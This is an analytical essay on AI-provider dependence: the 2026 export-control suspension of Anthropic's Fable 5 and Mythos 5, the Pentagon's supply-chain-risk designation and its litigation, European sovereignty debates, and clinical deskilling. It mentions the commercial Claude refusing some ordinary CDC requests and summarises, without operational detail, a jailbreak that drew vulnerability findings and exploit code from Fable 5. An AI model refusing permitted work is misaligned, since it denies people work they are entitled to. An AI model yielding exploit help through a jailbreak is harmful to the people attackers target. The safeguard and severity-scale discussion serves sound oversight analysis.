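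The department's past advisory opinions count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the House thought the department did not already have it.

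Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the department could make, which is that giving access to a model amounts to releasing the technology if it lets a competitor extract much of what the model can do. A rival laboratory can attempt this through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But in a similar case, the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

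A court would therefore probably have let the department control the parameters but not ordinary use, though no court ruled on either question.

### Review inside the government, and appeal from outside

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing a company's application for an export licence, but do not have to sign off when the bureau sends a letter saying that a company needs a licence (S&P Global, 2026). More agencies may therefore have a say in permitting a sale than in stopping it.

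Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House had already asked about this on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They noted that the provision on emerging technologies has its own requirement for interagency work and public notice, and asked on what basis the department could skip it. Kessler's answer was about letters of this kind in general, so it leaves open whether this letter, which relied on that provision, had to meet the requirement. The four members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide. The letter had given no reason for the restrictions.

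Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, not "on a phone call," and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments.

*'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) reports that European businesses were unsettled that a foreign government could cut them off with "no warning and no appeal." The claim that there was no appeal is not quite right. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, any person "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's actions can appeal within 45 days, in this case by 27 July. The appeal goes to the under secretary, who must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless he suspends it, and his decision is final within the department.

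An appeal would have been a weak remedy, because to grant it Kessler would have had to overrule a letter that his own superior had signed. A Canadian customer could have argued that the letter affected her directly. The accountant in Ohio would have had a harder time, since the letter didn't mention people like her and Anthropic had made the decision to cut her off. Customers also had trouble knowing what to dispute, because the letter wasn't public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Still, an appeal would have obliged somebody to put the reasons in writing.

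One customer, Legion LegalTech, instead sued the US government on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case when access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because the government lifted the restriction before a judge ruled on it, it can use the same legal theory again.

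### The security dispute

Officials believed they were dealing with a dangerous model whose safeguards had failed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a company both sides trusted had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of talks (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

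Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to the model, and worried that China might copy it. Semafor could not establish how the White House came to suspect this. Anthropic, which prohibits use of its products from within China, said officials had never raised the matter with it.

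Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that no frontier developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Before the launch, testers including the US government and the British institute had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

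Amazon's researchers reported that they got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated this work with other models. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

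Anthropic also explained why it thought the safeguards had mostly worked. Its classifiers block dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests that might come from an attacker or a defender. They also block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers therefore produces something harmless or routine. Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks reported so far were of this minor kind.

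The company ran these tests on its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the findings were what any defender would want from such a tool.

Much of the disagreement arose because Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a bigger gap in its safeguards. On the Friday afternoon, nobody could have told them how big that gap might get. The officials' concern was reasonable, and a company with a new product on sale should not be the only judge of it.

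But the order fit the worry poorly. As written, it left Fable 5 legally available to any American, including criminals. The government can correctly answer that export law reaches only foreigners and destinations abroad, but that is a reason to think it was the wrong law to use. The order also took Mythos 5 from the vetted defenders who had it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so officials learned nothing new about it from a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The suspicion about China would be a better reason if the evidence for it were good. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that describes the center's view fairly, it is hard to see what justified a 90-minute deadline.

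The two sides also disagree about the conversations that Friday. Officials describe hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic, while the company's source describes a call in which a threat was mentioned without details. Amodei seems to have known the outline at some point that day, since he reportedly argued on the phone that the jailbreak was narrow. Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its separate dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that this was the motive.

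### What Anthropic promised, and what users lost

Lutnick wrote on 30 June that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published four commitments on the same day:

- It will give the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and assign staff to help the evaluators.
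- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides a better basis for their argument on 12 June, though companies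 that sell models have an interest in low scores.

Some of these commitments extend work that Anthropic was already doing. Executive Order 14409 had made such cooperation voluntary only ten days before the letter. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government's position is close to that of Pettit's doorkeeper, who leaves the doors open but can still lock them.

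The settlement made Fable 5 less helpful to users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The programmers affected had no part in the negotiations. Anthropic did not publish how often the classifier blocks innocent requests, but said it would try to reduce these errors. Gizmodo reports that users had already complained, within hours of the launch, that the safeguards made Fable 5 close to unusable.

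### How much did customers depend on Fable 5?

All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers had an easy alternative. The clinic in the earlier example would lose 25 of its 100 a month by moving to another provider, but only 5 if an older model from the same provider gave 95 and worked with the same templates. It would also have had less than four days to come to rely on the better model.

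Switching to another model could be difficult for some companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that software set to use the newest model automatically might stop working, and that some companies would have to check customer contracts and sector rules before sending data to a replacement. The research firm Gartner advised managers to choose a substitute for each task instead of accepting Anthropic's default, and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the suspension harmed anyone.

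Evidence that the suspension harmed users is thin. SC Magazine UK described the disruption as widespread and gave Legion as its example. Legion's claim that its platform could not run is somewhat doubtful, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days and the company could still use Opus 4.8. Its argument that ground lost to competitors cannot be regained is more plausible. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but the reports of his remarks name no hospital and describe no harm to a patient. The loss to the AI Security Institute is better established, since it could not test a model without access to it.

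Later spending also suggests that most businesses could manage without Fable 5. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article from August 2026, reports that soon after Anthropic launched the smaller and cheaper Opus 5 in late July, businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Customers were also turning to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to cheap open-weight models from China and elsewhere. The suspension and the stricter safeguards may have discouraged buyers, so the figures do not show exactly how replaceable Fable 5 was in June. They are also weak evidence about the security teams that used Mythos 5, for whom having the best model mattered most.

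The rivals were not fully independent alternatives either. In late June, GPT-5.6 was still restricted to about 20 companies, so ordinary customers could use neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model. The US government was involved in both cases, and an official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Contracts with two American providers protect a customer if one fails, but not against a US government decision that affects both.

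The episode showed that customers depended little on one new model. The losses would have been far larger if the letter had covered every Claude model after two years of use, or every frontier model in the United States.

### Europe's response

The European Commission responded on Sunday, 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns. But he called these a "shared challenge" (Euronews, 2026) and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*), and neither she nor Regnier threatened any consequence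 in these statements.

The next day the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published a longer analysis, *Dependence Day?* (2026), which describes the suspension as the arrival of a "kill switch" that people had long warned about. It connects the episode with the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. Its most useful point is that an American service running in a French data centre can still be switched off from the United States, although hosting American companies' data centres may help France in negotiations. The Council wants governments to favour European suppliers when they buy technology, make it easier for customers to move between services, and reserve some European-funded computing power for building Europe's own frontier models.

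The Council claims too much when it treats the order as a deliberate move against non-American users in the race with China. A jailbreak triggered the order, and Americans lost the models too. The Council also says in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains at this stage. If so, Europe has more time than the rest of the analysis implies.

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the technological sovereignty package that the European Commission presented on 3 June, nine days before the letter arrived. The package, Europe's largest policy on the subject, targets about €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. One proposed law is about semiconductors, and another aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Only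 about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble." The EU starts from a poor position because it gets more than 80% of its technology from outside, and the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the suspension was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of the University of Munich called for an "Airbus moment," after the aircraft maker that several European countries built up together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build anything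 to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres, and back it with credible trade-policy threats.

A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June. Legion said it had one, and Anthropic still had to obey the government. Researchers at the University of Surrey rightly conclude that Britain should negotiate guarantees with the American government instead of relying on commercial contracts. But such a guarantee would probably have an exception for national security, which was the reason given in June. Röttger's threats deal with that problem better than a promise does, because they would give Washington something to lose. However, both sides know that the threats would be expensive to carry out.

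Building models in Europe would remove the problem if it worked. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the French company many politicians are counting on, had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity. Two other proposals would cost less. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford proposes smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that a gap of a few percentage points justifies a race. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

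Businesses seem less alarmed than politicians. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweigh sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still think this way. He argued that control comes in degrees, and that a company can secure the most important parts of its technology without giving up American suppliers.

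The launch of Mythos 5.1 in September supported those who distrust access by arrangement. Anthropic did not give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before the launch, although American bodies had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it either. The June export controls had ended by then, so lifting them had not given allies equal access.

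### What running an open-weight model solves

The suspension on the evening of 12 June would not have affected a hospital's use of an open-weight model it had already downloaded. The model would have run on the hospital's own machines, without an outside server checking users' authorization or nationality. Its behaviour would also stay the same from day to day, because nobody can change the parameters from outside, and patients' records need not leave the building. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more closely than one they can only send questions to.

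Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. This also worries security officials. If a developer published a model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 and somebody removed its safeguards, no government order could recall it. An open-weight model protects a hospital from losing access, but it gives a criminal gang the same protection.

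The next table compares how four fallbacks would fare under the June 2026 order and under an imagined order against all American AI and cloud companies.

| Fallback | What June 2026 would have done to it | What a US order against all American AI and cloud companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | Nothing | Cut it off |
| A rival American provider | Nothing, apart from GPT-5.6's restricted release | Cut it off |
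| An open-weight model on rented American machines | Nothing | Cut it off |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Nothing | Nothing at first, but repairs and new chips could become a problem |

Even the hospital in the last row depends on others. It needs chips, most likely from an American designer, and the United States already restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China. It needs staff who can keep the system running and secure, which a small clinic rarely has. It also needs someone to publish the next version of the model. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and said Europe needs several providers of its own. A hospital can use an old copy for years, but attackers will be using newer models.

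The other drawback of an open-weight model is lower quality. Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which suggests that an open-weight model is good enough for a fair amount of routine security work but doesn't show that it can replace Mythos 5 for the hardest tasks. The difference may hardly matter for the clinic's letters. A downloaded model kept ready for emergencies would be worth having even if the doctors preferred the hosted one on ordinary days, but it would need testing with the clinic's templates beforehand.

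The Commerce Department gained the most. It showed that it could withdraw a model worldwide by letter, and the government obtained promises of earlier access and computing power. Customers depended little on Fable 5, though many depend on American providers as a group. Government testers could examine the model and its safeguards, while customers had to rely on a leaked letter and Anthropic's account of Amazon's report. Customers could switch to older models, rivals or an open-weight copy. However, an appeal would have gone to the official who defended the order, and the only known lawsuit by a customer ended without a ruling.

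## Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain more than three months before the Commerce Department made the company withdraw two models. Unlike in the earlier cases, the customer was as powerful as the provider. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, relied on Anthropic's Claude models for classified work and could not replace them quickly. Anthropic could do without the department's money, but it could not easily do without the other customers the department could scare away.

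### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense had its own versions, called Claude Gov, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin.

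The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

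In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, a model could combine millions of records that officials may lawfully hold separately. He objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not reliable enough. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

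Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

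### What the designation forbids, and to whom

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it, including the department, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and a boycott by military suppliers. Formal letters dated 3 March cited two different statutes. According to Quartz (2026), the department had never used the designation against an American company before.

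| Measure | Whom it reached | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any company doing business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a 2010 procurement law | Suppliers of the department's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
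| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The department, and its contractors when they work for it | The Washington appeals court upheld it |

Hegseth's post was the broadest of these. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from hosting Claude for anybody. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the boycott.

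The surviving designation is narrower. A shipbuilder can still use Claude to design a ferry, but not to write software for a navy contract. Some firms may find it simpler to stop using Claude than to keep the two kinds of work apart. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so. The 2018 act also allows the government to exclude a company from contracts across all agencies. It had not issued such an order against Anthropic by the spring, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

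The measures also affected companies with no defence work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to a designation under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges to the other designation start in a trial court. Anthropic filed the trial court case in San Francisco.

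Lin ruled first, on 26 March. She temporarily blocked the measures before her, writing that no statute supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on 19 May.

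Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation under section 3252 baseless. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum, although the department's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence.

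The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The department later dropped this argument, and nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the department tests each version and decides whether to install it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close here," which makes it difficult to believe that he thought Anthropic would sabotage the military.

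On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The statement was accurate because Lin had struck down only one of the two designations and the other was still in force, though it sounded like defiance of her.

The Washington court upheld that other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

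The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 is about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin thought this meant hidden attacks, and that a company openly arguing over contract terms was not planning one. The 2018 act covers any person, and has "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, explains how much the majority inferred from that verb. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," and took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with no bad motive required.

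Henderson read the same list of verbs as describing deception by "nefarious actors." She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable. That seems right, and it is a broad consequence to draw from one verb. The majority's reading also makes it less risky for a supplier to keep quiet about its limits than to write them into a contract.

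But the wording doesn't fully explain why the courts disagreed, because Anthropic raised constitutional objections in both. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, while the majority in Washington found that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges differed mainly over how far to trust the department on national security. At the May hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin's answer to this argument was that it applies equally to every other company's models, as the government had conceded in her court.

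On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's judgment (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not responded by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime contractors are barred from using Claude on the department's work, but Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

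### How much each side needed the other

The department's own statements suggest that it depended heavily on Claude. Michael admitted in May that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor," and explained that integrating a model into classified systems is much harder than running software on a public cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth's post had said that Anthropic would go on serving the department for up to six months. The department was therefore prepared to keep using a supposed saboteur's product during a war because it could not replace it sooner.

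But Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the announcements on 27 February. The only description of that agreement's terms in the court record comes from a leaked internal memo, in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater." This suggests that OpenAI did get some kind of safeguard, but Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business. A signed agreement also doesn't show how soon OpenAI's models could do the classified work that Claude was doing.

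Anthropic depended much less on the contract itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars." If that means at least $2 billion, the contract accounted for no more than a twentieth of the threatened loss. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin had blocked most of the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what their effect would have been. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) warned that a large loss of revenue or investment might make it hard for Anthropic to keep developing its models.

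In Emerson's terms, the two sides began with fairly equal power over each other. If they had just stopped working together, Anthropic would have lost up to $100 million a year and the department would have spent months replacing its main model. The designation made Anthropic's loss perhaps twenty times larger by drawing in customers who had no part in the dispute, while the department's loss stayed the same. Unlike the department, the clinic in the earlier example can cancel only its own subscription and can't order its suppliers to cancel theirs.

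The department has since tried to reduce its dependence by finding other suppliers. "Never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," Michael said. But it did not drop Anthropic entirely. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had Mythos Preview by April.

### Should a supplier limit what an army may do?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His underlying argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how to defend the country and whom the government may watch, and that nobody elected Amodei. If some lawful kind of surveillance is objectionable, Congress can prohibit it, and the prohibition will bind every supplier and agency.

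Someone also has to interpret the limits in a contract. Searching ten million phone records is presumably mass surveillance, but searching ten thousand might not be, and an officer who asked the company whether a search was allowed would be giving it a say in an operation. Michael stated in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the fact that best supports the government's side, because a commander under attack shouldn't have to wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the two limits, but promising exceptions by phone comes close to such a role.

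Models can also refuse requests without anyone at the company deciding they should. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Claude Gov was a different product. Still, a military has reason to worry about software that may decline an instruction. Lawfare argues that the designation went beyond the statute but grants that Claude raises some real concerns about vendor reliability.

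Anthropic's supporters reply that declining to sell something is not a veto. The department could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so but objected to the punishment. The punishment resembles what Mann calls despotic power, which begins where routine negotiation ends. Contract talks are routine negotiation, and a government that can ruin a supplier over its terms has little need for them. Other companies would notice the punishment too. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies warned in a brief to Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong.

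Pettit's doorkeeper could stand for either Anthropic or the department. The department had installed fixed copies of the model that Anthropic could neither change nor switch off, so it was less exposed to its provider than almost any other customer in these cases, at least until it wanted the next version. If it had rented the model over the internet, as the clinic does, it would have depended on Anthropic's goodwill every day, and it would have been right to find that intolerable in wartime. Anthropic, meanwhile, had to worry about an official who could cut it off from much of its market with a letter.

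Still, a supplier's refusal is a limited check. OpenAI signed within hours, so Anthropic's stand may have delayed the uses it objected to without preventing them. For a refusal to do more, several leading companies would have to hold to the same limits, as Emerson's workers do by refusing together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. A company's limits also last only as long as its leaders want them to. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could later drop the other two, so a law against mass surveillance with AI would be a more durable check.

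The argument from democracy is a good reason for the government to choose suppliers that accept its terms, but not to stop other customers from dealing with one that doesn't. The hardest case is in between, when a contractor builds Claude into something it sells to the department. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. She pointed to a rule that bars excluded companies from subcontracts above $45,000, but that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, which might well include Claude. So the department may have had a real gap to close, but it could have done so by telling its contractors which models they may use on its work, without calling an American company a potential saboteur.

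The military gained a model for intelligence and hacking work, and came to depend on it so much that it allowed itself six months to replace the model. Anthropic depended little on the contract but heavily on customers whom the government could scare off. The department could test each version of Claude, but Anthropic could not see how the military used it. Anthropic learned the basis for the designation only by suing. It could refuse the new terms and appeal to the courts, which have so far issued conflicting rulings. The Americans whom the department might watch had no say in the contract and would have no obvious way to find out if it changed.

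## Losing the ability to do without AI: skills, habits and the retirement of GPT-4o

The clinic in the earlier example is still free to cancel its contract and write its own letters, but it has become much less able to do so. In the first month it could have switched back in an afternoon. After two years the typists have left, and the youngest doctors have never written a referral letter from a blank page. The Department of Defense was in much the same position. It was free to stop using Claude at once but allowed itself six months to replace it.

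In Emerson's terms, the clinic's alternative has got worse, so the clinic depends more on the provider even though the provider has done nothing. A manager can see that the typists have gone and the diary is fuller. Fading skill is harder to notice, because the letters stay good for as long as the model works. To detect it, somebody has to take the AI away and measure what people can do alone.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

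During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the tool then ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the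 fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

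The examinations with AI give some support to that suspicion. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn, though the difference could be due to chance. A review of 20 trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the tool was helping that much and the rate still fell, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already got worse at working without it. The Polish figures cannot show which explanation is right.

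The fall was also uneven between male and female doctors. The five women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to come down on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the centres that started highest.

Several doctors responded to the study in the same journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other work, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, which suggests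 they were waiting for the tool's markings. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they meant the study to generate hypotheses and call for proper trials. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes the longer-term results of a different study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with such tools.

Three months is a short time in which to forget how to do something after 28 years of doing it, so if the effect is real, it seems more likely to be a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. A change of habit may also be quicker to reverse.

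### Programmers who never learn the skill

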